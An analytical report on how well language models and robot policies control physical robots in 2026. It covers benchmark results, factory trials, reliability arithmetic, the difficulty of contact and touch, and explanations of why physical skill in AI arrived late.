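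The pattern of successes also suggests that OpenAI did not train Astra on a large amount of robot data. Policies trained on robot demonstrations are good at inserting tubes and building towers, but weak at tasks whose instructions take some thought. Astra has the opposite strengths, and more robot data would probably have improved its skill at contact. Claude Opus 5.5, from a different company, has almost the same profile. Google has trained robot models for years, but its general-purpose Argon came last of the four models on RoboColiseum. The difference in reasoning time weakens that comparison.

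Anthropic stated in June 2026 that Claude's progress in programming a robot dog did not result from a concerted effort on robotics. The statement comes directly from the developer, but it concerns an earlier model and a task that was mostly software engineering, and it provides little evidence about how OpenAI trained Astra.

The best argument that Astra received special training is that it completed 22.5% of RoboDojo attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% with the same harness. OpenAI also has a motive, since it employs roboticists and, according to 虎嗅, plans to build humanoid robots, although it closed an earlier robotics team because robot data was so expensive.

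However, a moderate improvement in each step of a task can look like the sudden arrival of a new ability, because failures compound. A model that gets each step of an eight-step task right 55% of the time completes the whole task only 0.8% of the time (0.55⁸ ≈ 0.008). At 83% per step, it completes the task 22.5% of the time (0.83⁸ ≈ 0.225). In July, Berman and colleagues had already seen newer models get further into each task, even when the models didn't finish it.

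Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis of robot benchmarks published on 23 November, reports that the newest language models control robots better than their coding scores would predict. This suggests that robot skill is not simply a by-product of whatever makes models better at coding. Developers may have begun to train models for robotics, which would make commercial sense after September's results. The gap could also come from better vision and spatial reasoning, which coding tests barely measure, or from better harnesses like the one Wang and colleagues built.

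On this evidence, general training probably accounts for most of what Astra could do in September. This is less certain for models released since then, because their developers knew that robot control was possible and could have trained for it. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without robot data. Google ran the reverse experiment in 2023, when it trained a version of RT-2 without web data, but only a few companies could afford to run the direct test on a model as large as Astra.

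## How reliable and dexterous robots are in late 2026

Most of the evidence about language models that control robots directly comes from simulators. Google DeepMind has the most detailed public record for real robots because it published success rates for individual tasks with its July and November 2026 VLAs. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, looked in August for equivalent success rates from Figure, Tesla and Unitree and found none.

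### Two fingers and five

Google DeepMind released the VLA Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. Earlier versions controlled only a humanoid's upper body, while this one also controls the legs. In one demonstration, the humanoid Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up a watering can, carried it to some shelves and put it in a bin on the bottom shelf.

Google DeepMind tested one trained model on three combinations of robot and hand. The success rates below come from the company's own chart, which Utomo reproduces.

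| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Franka F3 Duo, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Collecting various tools into a set | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered SharpaWave hand | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
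| Apollo 2, Inspire hand, whole body moving | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking up from the floor | 45.7% |

The gripper tasks average 81% and the SharpaWave tasks 49%. Utomo concludes that extra degrees of freedom made fine work worse, but the chart doesn't compare the gripper and the five-fingered hand on the same task. Tying a bag may be harder than putting a part in a hole, regardless of the hand used.

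The two light bulb tasks allow a fairer comparison because the robot, hand and object stay the same and only the movement changes. The model unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in, which requires lining up the threads first, only 36% of the time. A robot that is reliable at one task can therefore fail often at a very similar one.

Parada said the model could complete delicate actions such as tying knots and sealing a ziplock bag. Both are below 50% on the chart, and Google DeepMind acknowledges in the caption that work with several fingers "remains challenging". The robots were also slow. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that they paused over movements people make without thinking. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, told reporters that true dexterity was still far off and that people, unlike robots, adjust after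 one or two mistakes.

In another test from July, Google DeepMind had its planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, give instructions to a VLA on a real robot and, separately, to a person steering a robot by remote control. According to Utomo, the planner succeeded 60% of the time with the VLA and 74% with the person. Replacing the VLA with a person removed about a third of the failures, which indicates that those came from movement. The rest presumably came from poor instructions or from tasks that were hard for the person too, so better movement alone would not have made the system reliable.

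Results from outside Google are similar for simple work. *TAO-DA* (September 2026) compared policies on a two-armed humanoid after fine-tuning each on the same remote-control recordings. On tasks that needed one arm, such as grasping an object or putting it in a given place, the average success rate was 88.4% for the paper's own model, 82.0% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 and 80.5% for π0.5. The order of the three models is uncertain because each test had only 20 attempts, and a policy that succeeds 18 times in 20 could have a true success rate from about 68% to 99%. The evidence is stronger that good policies in 2026 succeeded at familiar one-armed tasks roughly four times in five or better.

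### What changed in November

Parada (2026) announced the next version of the VLA on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Google DeepMind evaluated it on more than 200 real tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports an overall relative gain in success rate of 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task, and a gain in speed of 20% to 30%.

The report also lists results for seven of the tasks.

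| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brush rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

The average across these seven tasks rose from about 5% to 70%, a fourteenfold gain. Even a relative gain of 100% is only a doubling, so these seven must be among the largest improvements and are a poor guide to the other tasks. They are still impressive, because several involve tools or cloth, which earlier policies handled badly, and the two releases were little more than three months apart.

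The July and November charts can't be reliably combined into one trend, though. In July, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded 32% of the time at a dustpan task, but the earlier model in the November chart never succeeded at one, so either the tasks differed or that earlier model was not Gemini Robotics 2. 智东西's list also doesn't separate grippers from five-fingered hands, so it doesn't show how much the hands improved.

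In July, Parada said the company was still working towards human-level dexterity. On the product page for its new model, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind claims that it "unlocks human-level dexterity". The published success rates don't support that. The model folded a pair of trousers on 40% of attempts, far less often than a healthy adult would.

Part of the progress came from Google's general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon. 智东西 reports that Argon built simulated copies of real scenes and generated thousands of variations for the robot to practise in. It also used videos of failed attempts to suggest what had gone wrong, and tested fixes in simulation and on real robots. If this works well, better general models could speed up robot training even if they never control a robot.

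Google DeepMind also added a method that adjusts the robot's movements during a task to avoid hazards. This raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. Without the starting rates, we can't tell from these gains how often the robot still moved unsafely.

### The 96% at Mercedes-Benz

The best-known result for Gemini Robotics 2.5 comes from working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes the job, called kitting, in which the Apollo 2 robot took loose metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line would need them. Gemini Robotics ER planned and tracked the work, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Together they succeeded 96% of the time.

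That 96% rate is high for a humanoid handling loose parts outside a laboratory. Jeff Cardenas, the head of Apollo 2's maker, Apptronik, said that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line, and that the model had improved substantially after a few weeks of further training. The 96% therefore reflects preparation for this job, not what the model would achieve on an unfamiliar factory task.

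Google DeepMind did not publish how long the robot worked, how many attempts it made or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网科技. Blanco (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, found no public protocol or independent measurement of the trial as of late November. The company called the sorting autonomous, but without a protocol, outsiders cannot know how often workers cleared a jam or handed the robot a part, or whether those attempts counted as failures.

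The meaning of the 96% success rate also depends on whether Google DeepMind counted brackets or containers. If a container holds ten brackets, the robot's errors are independent, and 96% is the rate for each bracket, then the robot fills 66% of containers without an error (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). If 96% is instead the rate for whole containers, the robot places each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time and makes about a tenth as many mistakes.

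A measured success rate is more reliable when it comes from more attempts. If a robot succeeds in 24 of 25 attempts, or 96%, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. If it succeeds in 480 of 500, which is also 96%, the true rate would be between about 94% and 98%.

### Failures per shift

Siemens disclosed more about an earlier trial at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) reports that the trial lasted two weeks in January 2026. The robot, HMND 01 Alpha from the British company Humanoid, has a human-like upper body on wheels. It took plastic containers off a stack, carried them to a conveyor and set them down for workers to collect. It ran for more than eight hours, moved 60 containers an hour and succeeded at more than 90% of its picks and placements.

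This job is easier than the one at Mercedes-Benz in some ways, because the containers are large and rigid and a wheeled base doesn't have to balance. But the report gives a speed and a duration, which make it possible to estimate failures.

At 60 moves an hour, an eight-hour shift contains 480 moves. The table shows the expected number of failures per shift, 480 × (1 − p), for several values of p, the success rate per move. The 96% row assumes that the Mercedes-Benz figure counts single parts and that the robot works at the Siemens pace, but Google DeepMind has confirmed neither.

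| Success rate per move | Failures per shift | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 10 minutes |
| 96% | 19 | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 5 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99.8% | 1 | About one shift |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | About 21 shifts |

Siemens reported a success rate above 90%, so 48 failures is an upper estimate. Even so, a robot could complete the eight-hour shift described in the headline and still need help dozens of times.

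How reliable a factory needs a robot to be depends on how much disruption each failure causes. If a worker can fix a failure in two minutes, 48 failures a shift take 96 minutes, and one person could look after about five robots. At a 96% success rate, the same person could look after twelve. This may be good enough for moving containers, where a mistake delays one box. If every mistake stops a production line, even one per shift may be too many, and limiting mistakes to one per shift already requires a 99.8% success rate.

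Manufacturers' own quality targets can be far stricter. Six Sigma, a method that Motorola developed in the 1980s, aims for no more than 3.4 defects per million opportunities. At the Siemens pace, that would be one failure in more than 600 shifts. But a dropped bracket that somebody notices and replaces never becomes a defect in a car, so it is better to apply the target only to mistakes that nobody catches.

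Retries would help here, as they do on long chores. If the Siemens robot detected every failed move and retried it once, the 48 failures would fall to about five, although the published rate may already include retries.

The success rate of the movement itself tends to get harder to raise as it approaches 100%. Utomo quotes a roboticist who thinks it is easy to write an algorithm that folds T-shirts 90% of the time, because a robot can let the cloth hang still, find the corners and bring them together. He thinks reaching 99%, or folding so quickly that the cloth is still swinging, is far more complex.

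### The Robot Intelligence Index

Individual trials can't show how fast the whole field is improving, because each uses its own tasks and robots. Playground tries to measure this with the Robot Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one rating per policy. It uses the same scale as chess ratings. If policy A is rated d points above policy B, the odds that A outscores B on the same benchmark are

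odds = 10^(d/400)

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of about 120 points means 2 to 1. In October 2024 the best policy was π0, with a rating of about 1250. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, has a rating of 2051. That lead of about 800 points means odds of 10^(800/400), or about 100 to 1.

The odds measure how likely Astra is to do better than π0, not how much better it does. They don't mean that Astra completes a hundred times as many tasks or makes a hundredth of the mistakes. A policy that beat π0 by one percentage point on every benchmark could also earn a very high rating.

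Over two years, the best policy's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, roughly four times as fast. Playground also compares the last three months, when the odds rose more than ninefold, with the previous 12 months, when they rose only 2.4-fold. That contrast is larger partly because growth in those 12 months was slower than the two-year trend.

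Other figures from Playground confirm that the best robot policies have recently improved, rather than just changed rank. On five benchmarks tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. On precision tasks, the leading policy made no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but its odds then rose 21-fold. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes in 100 attempts on Artificial Analysis's humanoid test also suggest rapid improvement, though the test offers no comparison with earlier years.

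Language models now hold the top two places. Policies built only for robots are improving too, but Playground finds that they are still on the slower, two-year trend.

### One in ten of the hardest tasks

A model can have a high rating and still fail most of the time. On RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots, the top language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens.

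Most of that time and money goes on failures. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the robot needs ten attempts on average for each success, so a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50. The $115 covers only the language model, so the robot and the people who reset the scene would cost extra.

Playground projects that if the pace since September holds for another year, the top system will complete about nine in ten of these tasks, each taking about 3 minutes and costing $12. If progress returns to the two-year trend, it will complete about a quarter of them, at roughly $46 each. The $12 figure is consistent with the projected success rate, because a robot that succeeds nine times in ten needs 1.1 attempts per success, which lowers the cost to about $12.80 even if each attempt costs as much as before.

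The assumption about pace is the weak point. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra together added 281 points to the top rating within eight days in November, about three quarters of the three-month gain. Before that, the leading models had stayed at odds of roughly 20 to 1 against π0 since September. The five-week doubling time comes from fitting a smooth curve to what was largely one jump, and one jump is poor evidence of the pace over the following year.

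Playground believes that the jump came from laboratories fine-tuning their models for robot use. If so, rapid gains could follow as developers gather data and learn what works, or progress could slow once the easy improvements have been made. The gains have not yet spread to every developer. Between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's models improved greatly at coding but gained only 70 points on the robot index.

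The projection also depends on how ratings convert into completed tasks. A year of five-week doublings would multiply the odds of outscoring π0 by about 1,350 (2^10.4), but going from one success in ten to nine in ten multiplies the odds of success by only 81 (from 1/9 to 9). So Playground evidently assumes that a higher rating only partly carries over to the hardest tasks. That is sensible, but nobody has yet observed whether the conversion holds at such high ratings. If the fast pace lasted six months and then stopped, the same conversion would give a success rate of about 50% on the hardest tasks.

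Playground offers to evaluate other companies' models, so it benefits when developers care about robot benchmarks and expect rapid change. This is a reason to check its forecast, but not to dismiss its measurements. The forecast of nine in ten is best read as what would happen if November's jump were repeated several times. The estimate of one in four is more cautious and rests on a much longer record of two years.

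Even in the faster projection, Playground derives all the savings from fewer failures, so an attempt would still take about three minutes. The Siemens robot, doing a much simpler job, was already moving a container every minute in January.

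## Why contact, touch and precision are hard for robots

Within days of GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, the start-up RoboCurve tested it on two physical tasks that look alike, and the results were very different. The start-up investor Y Combinator describes RoboCurve as a public benefit corporation that evaluates AI models on real robots. RoboCurve connected Astra to a pair of robot arms and gave it pictures from three cameras, one above the table and one on each wrist. Astra chose positions for the grippers, as in the simulated tests.

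According to 虎嗅, Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. In many of the failures, it found the piece, gripped it by the knob and carried it to the slot, but could not insert it. Claude Fable 5.1 put the block into the bowl in 8 of 20 attempts. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that both models failed at fine precision. Each attempt cost $0.94 with Astra and $2.12 with Fable.

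Twenty attempts is a small sample, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Astra's true success rate is probably at least 75% with the block and at most 32% with the puzzle piece.

### The same error in a bowl and a slot

A bowl tolerates large mistakes. If it is 15 centimetres wide and the block is 4, the robot can let go about 5 centimetres off-centre and the block still falls in. A puzzle slot might allow an error of 2 millimetres. Suppose the gripper's errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of σ in each horizontal direction. The chance of ending up within a distance r of the target is then

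P = 1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²)

| Typical error (σ) | Bowl, r = 50 mm | Puzzle slot, r = 2 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | Almost 100% | 3% |
| 4 mm | Almost 100% | 12% |
| 2 mm | Almost 100% | 39% |
| 1 mm | Almost 100% | 86% |

A typical error of about 4 millimetres would roughly reproduce both of RoboCurve's results. The table doesn't measure Astra's real accuracy, because these tolerances are invented and Astra could correct itself between movements. But it shows how the same level of accuracy can produce almost perfect results on one task and very poor results on another.

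The table also suggests why progress on precision tasks can be uneven. Halving the error from 8 millimetres to 4 adds 9 percentage points to the success rate, but reducing it from 4 to 1 adds 74. That may partly explain the sudden rise in precision on Playground's index after a year without progress.

### A peg that misses its hole

Better aim would solve only part of the problem, because the robot also has to cope with what happens when two surfaces meet. Suppose it has to put a peg into a hole half a millimetre wider than the peg. The peg can be at most a quarter of a millimetre off-centre, but the robot's camera-based estimate of the hole's position is off by 2 millimetres. These measurements are invented, as are the forces and speeds below.

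1. The robot lowers the peg, and its edge lands on the rim of the hole. The force on the peg was zero until this moment, so nothing warned the robot that it was about to miss.
2. The robot's target is 5 millimetres further down, so the arm keeps pushing. An arm that is trying to reach a fixed position behaves like a stiff spring, with a force F = kx, where x is the remaining distance and k is the stiffness. At 20 newtons per millimetre, the force is 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object. That is enough to break a delicate part.
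3. Pushing harder doesn't help, so the robot has to search. It can limit the downward force to a few newtons and slide the peg over the surface in a spiral. If the turns are half a millimetre apart, the peg covers every point within 2 millimetres after travelling about 25 millimetres.
4. At 5 millimetres per second, the search takes five seconds, but the peg is over the hole for a tenth of a second at most. The robot has to detect the drop and stop moving sideways within that time.
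5. Once the peg is in the hole, its angle matters. The largest possible tilt, in radians, is roughly the clearance divided by the depth. At a depth of 5 millimetres, the peg can lean by about 6 degrees, but at 20 millimetres it can lean by only 1.4. If it presses against both sides of the hole, friction can jam it, and more force may wedge it tighter.

Astra responds far too slowly for step 4. It could write a small program to run the search, but the program would still need a way to detect the drop.

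Factories have used robots to fit pegs into holes for decades. Engineers avoid most of the difficulty by using clamps that hold each part in a known position and springy wrists that let the peg shift sideways when it meets the edge of the hole. This works well when the parts and their positions are always the same, but a household robot can't rely on that.

### Slips, hidden surfaces and cloth

Picking something up depends on friction. If two fingers each press on a cup with force N, friction can support a weight of up to 2μN, where μ measures how well the surfaces grip each other. For a cup that weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams), each finger has to press with 3 newtons if μ is 0.5. If the cup is wet, which a camera may not detect, and μ falls to 0.2, each finger has to press with 7.5 newtons, which might crush a paper cup.

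Friction usually weakens once surfaces start to slide, so a slipping object speeds up. People tighten their grip within about a tenth of a second, without thinking. A robot that takes half a second to react, as π0 sometimes does, is likely to be too late, since a falling cup drops 1.2 metres in that time.

The camera also becomes less useful just as contact begins, because the gripper's fingers cover the surfaces they touch. A camera on the wrist gives a good view as the gripper approaches a cup, but it can't see between a fingertip and the cup.

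Soft materials are also difficult because describing their shape takes many numbers. Six numbers describe the position and angle of a rigid block, but a simple computer model of a towel, with a grid of 20 by 20 points, needs 1,200, and folds may hide many of the points. A robot doesn't need to know where every point is, though, because it can pull a corner and see whether the towel lies flat. The roboticist Benjie Holson estimates that the robots he has watched on video are accurate to between 1 and 3 centimetres, which he considers good enough to fold towels and T-shirts. This helps explain why a policy can fold laundry but have trouble with a peg.

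Language models have recently made progress with soft materials. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes Ember-0, a test in which models control a real two-armed robot. Before November, all 143 valid attempts to spread out a crumpled T-shirt had failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, and was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope. Its average success rate over 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each, was 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for the original GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. 量子位 reports gains across the test, including on a task that requires careful control of force.

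### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for about fifty years, argues in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the industry is trying to teach dexterity with the wrong data. His argument begins with human hands.

In an experiment from Roland Johansson's touch laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other sensors, in the muscles and tendons, measure stretch and tension.

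Brooks points out that the training data contains little information about touch. When he wrote the essay, Figure planned to teach its humanoids new skills from first-person videos of people, and Tesla was recording workers who wore five cameras on helmets and backpacks. Video shows where a hand went but not how hard it pressed. He considers teleoperation only slightly better, because the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. However, Brooks noted in an earlier essay, *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025), that data gloves sometimes record the forces operators apply.

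Supporters of learning from video often point out that neural networks mastered speech, pictures and text once they had enough examples. Brooks replies that in each case, people had already worked out how to record what mattered. Telephone engineers had determined which parts of a sound a listener needs, cameras could store a scene for someone elsewhere to see, and writing had done the same for language. Nobody has an equivalent technology for recording, sending or replaying touch.

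Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most policies turn the latest observation directly into an action. He suspects people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so a robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He calls the idea that they could replace human workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking". He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids.

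The match experiment is good evidence that touch makes people faster and more accurate. But the woman still lit the match with numb fingertips, and she had not had weeks to practise. However, she could feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and many robots have no comparable senses.

Many newer vision models are transformers, which have much less structure copied from an animal's visual system and still learn well from enough pictures. This weakens the comparison with speech and pictures in one respect, because Brooks says image recognition depended on networks with that structure. His point about the lack of touch recordings stands, since transformers still need the pictures to learn from.

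### What robots can do without touch

People who operate robots remotely provide some of the best evidence against Brooks. They can plug in network cables and fold shirts with simple grippers while relying mainly on what they see. The view must therefore contain enough information for these jobs, so a policy with the same view could, in principle, learn them too.

Brooks is right that demonstrations leave out most of what a hand feels, but a robot can make up for part of the loss. Human operators have handled objects all their lives, so when they see a wet glass they already know roughly how slippery and fragile it is. A robot has to learn this some other way, and one option is trial and error. If pressing too hard makes an attempt fail, reinforcement learning makes hard pressing less likely, even if nobody has ever measured the force. Through this kind of practice, Physical Intelligence's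 robot learned to plug in a cable faster than its human operators could.

In 2018, OpenAI's Dactyl system learned in simulation to turn an object around in a real five-fingered hand, and later versions manipulated a Rubik's Cube. The hand had touch sensors in its fingertips, but OpenAI did not use them for the first task, which shows that a robot can do something dexterous without a sense of touch. But Dactyl had trained specifically for that task, and Brooks complains that humanlike robot hands do one task well and don't generalise.

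Generalist's *The Robots Build Now, Too* describes a more varied task, in which a robot looks at a small Lego structure that a person has built and copies it. The company reports that one model turns camera images into 100 commands per second, without task-specific engineering. Joining the bricks requires sub-millimetre accuracy and well-timed presses. The company ran this test internally and reported the results itself, so they are weaker evidence than a benchmark that outsiders can run.

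A robot without touch sensors can detect contact indirectly. If software commands an arm to move down 5 millimetres and the arm stops after 1, something is probably in the way. Zhou and colleagues' harness reports any such shortfall to Astra after every movement. The shortfall can show that a peg has hit a surface, but not which edge it hit or whether it is starting to slip.

### Giving robots a sense of touch

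Engineers can also build sensors that measure contact directly. One common design, which MIT researchers introduced as GelSight, puts a small camera behind a pad of soft gel. When the pad presses against an object, the camera photographs the dents in the gel. If the gel has dots printed on it, their movement shows how hard the object is pulling sideways, which can warn of a slip. Because the sensor produces images, a robot policy can process them with the same kind of encoder it uses for ordinary images.

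A gel camera can store hours of contact as video, but each sensor covers only a small patch, and different designs produce different pictures of the same contact. No public archive of these recordings matches the scale of the photographs and text on the web.

Brooks praises one attempt to collect better data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT attached a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's hand. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's movements, and sensors record what those fingers touch. The wearer feels some of the resistance at the joints, but not the texture or slip that a bare fingertip would detect. Brooks considers this an improvement on video, though still far from capturing everything a person feels.

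General-purpose language models can also use touch readings. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues gave touch readings to GPT-6 Astra, which used them to correct its actions during a task. They did not train a separate policy to interpret the readings. This suggests better sensors could help language models too, though a small, fast controller would still have to tighten the grip after a slip.

### How much of the argument survives

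Brooks makes two easily confused claims: a robot needs touch while it works, and its training data must include touch. The evidence from cables, cloth and Lego counts against both as general rules. So does the rise in Astra's precision score after Wang and colleagues gave it better position information and more frequent checks.

A narrower version of the argument is still convincing. Video alone doesn't record contact forces, so a robot has to learn them from sensors or from practice. Practice has worked best on one small job at a time, but Brooks wants a robot that can do whatever a person can. He cites his colleague Holson's list of fifteen challenges that any eight-year-old could manage, including hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Learning to plug in a cable does little to prepare a robot for either task.

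His forecast of more than ten years is less certain, because he made it before the rapid gains of late 2026. But those gains came mainly from better models, and part of the problem is mechanical. According to Brooks, nobody had yet built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Most robots still use two fingers that open and close in parallel, a design from the 1960s, and the German manufacturer Schunk sells more than a thousand versions of it.

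## Why physical skill came late: evolution, data and selective attention

Difficulty handling physical contact explains why a robot fumbles a peg, but not the odd order in which AI has progressed. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Programs became good at recognising objects in photographs around 2012 and at conversation about ten years later. In November 2026, one of the best robot policies still succeeded in folding trousers on only 40% of attempts.

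Researchers have attributed the late arrival of physical skill to evolution, a shortage of recorded data, and how easily a program can check an answer. Some sceptics reply that people noticed only the cases that fit Moravec's paradox.

### Old skills and hidden computation

Moravec's own explanation was evolutionary. He wrote in *Mind Children* that the brain's sensory and motor areas contain "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", a passage the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026). Moravec thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, picking up a cup feels easy because evolution has made us good at it and we don't notice the work our brains do. Long division takes very little computation, but it feels hard because we are bad at it.

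In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec also tried to estimate how much computation the brain does. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did similar work.

1. The retina processes about ten images per second. Each has a million points, and the retina detects edges and motion at every point.
2. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take 10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
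3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked this estimate against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, roughly one thirtieth of the estimate. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. This is a weak check because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply to chess.

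The estimate had also grown. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls a figure of 10¹² in the 1970s and 10¹³ in the 1980s, which rose to 10¹⁴ when he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by neuron count. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2030.

The estimate has held up fairly well. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, used a different method, multiplying the brain's 100 trillion synapses by the 1 to 100 times each fires per second. This gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, similar to the speed of one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. A high-end graphics card for a home computer now performs about 10¹⁴ simple calculations per second and costs a few thousand dollars, so the hardware forecast was close too. But nobody has used such a card to make a robot as dexterous as a person, so computing power was not the only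 thing missing. Moravec had allowed for this in a reply to critics published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where he wrote that unconscious skill also requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

That knowledge can't all be inherited. According to Erdil, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while storing one byte for each synapse would take 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Our genes therefore can't specify in any detail how to grasp a cup. Evolution could only shape the brain's structure and the way it learns, and each child has to learn the rest.

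Erdil also points out that an old skill is not necessarily hard for machines. Basic communication is ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He thinks evolution refined a skill heavily only if it was both old and important for survival and reproduction. Almost everybody became good at such skills, and we tend to call a task easy when people differ little in how well they do it. In December 2024 he predicted that AI would automate mathematics, software engineering and digital art before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

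### The 100,000-year data gap

A different explanation is that machines learn from what people have recorded, and people have recorded very little about how to move. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest comparable robot dataset he knew of contained about one year of data, which a fleet of robots and operators had collected in under a year. At that rate, matching the web data would take 100,000 years.

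The two figures aren't directly comparable, since an hour of reading may teach a model more or less than an hour of robot movement. Using more robots can also speed up collection, because ten thousand robots can record ten thousand hours of data in an hour. Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, doesn't expect the wait to last that long. He uses the figure to argue that companies should combine learning with conventional engineering, put robots to work on narrow jobs now and keep the data. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. But package sorting involves only a few kinds of movement, and he thinks a general-purpose robot needs much more variety.

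LeCun made a related argument about what children see on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes. That is roughly 50 times as much data as a language model's training text, which he put at about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each. He concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing the world and interacting with it.

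His numbers have since changed. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that in 2026 he put all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes and the child's visual input at about the same, which implies only about 2 megabytes per second from the eyes. With the volumes about equal, the remaining argument is about content. Video shows how objects fall, slide and splash, which text mostly doesn't. Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, had objected in 2024 that language packs more information into each byte. Byte counts therefore don't settle how much a model can learn from either source.

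Robot developers have responded by collecting more data. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from late 2025, describes 270,000 hours of real manipulation and declares, "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". By the time of *GEN-1*, in 2026, the dataset had grown to half a million hours, but the company acknowledged that the model could not do every task. Either the claim was premature or something besides data was limiting what the robot could do.

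Video of people using their hands is a cheaper source of training data. Goldberg doubted in 2025 that ordinary video would help much, because software cannot reliably recover exact finger movements from 2D images. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that rough estimates were still useful. The researchers trained a model on 20,854 hours of video from cameras that people wore, using software to estimate the position of each hand. They then added about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks, followed by a small set of robot demonstrations for each test. The tests used robot hands with 22 degrees of freedom and included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The full method raised the average success rate by 54% over a model without the human-video pretraining. The paper concludes that human video makes robot data more useful but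 doesn't replace it.

They also found that errors in predicting hand movements fell by about the same amount each time the hours of video doubled. *Motus2* (August 2026) reports the same pattern for video from stereo cameras. *Open-HumanWAM* (November 2026) cites a study in which human recordings worked better than the same number of hours of robot recordings.

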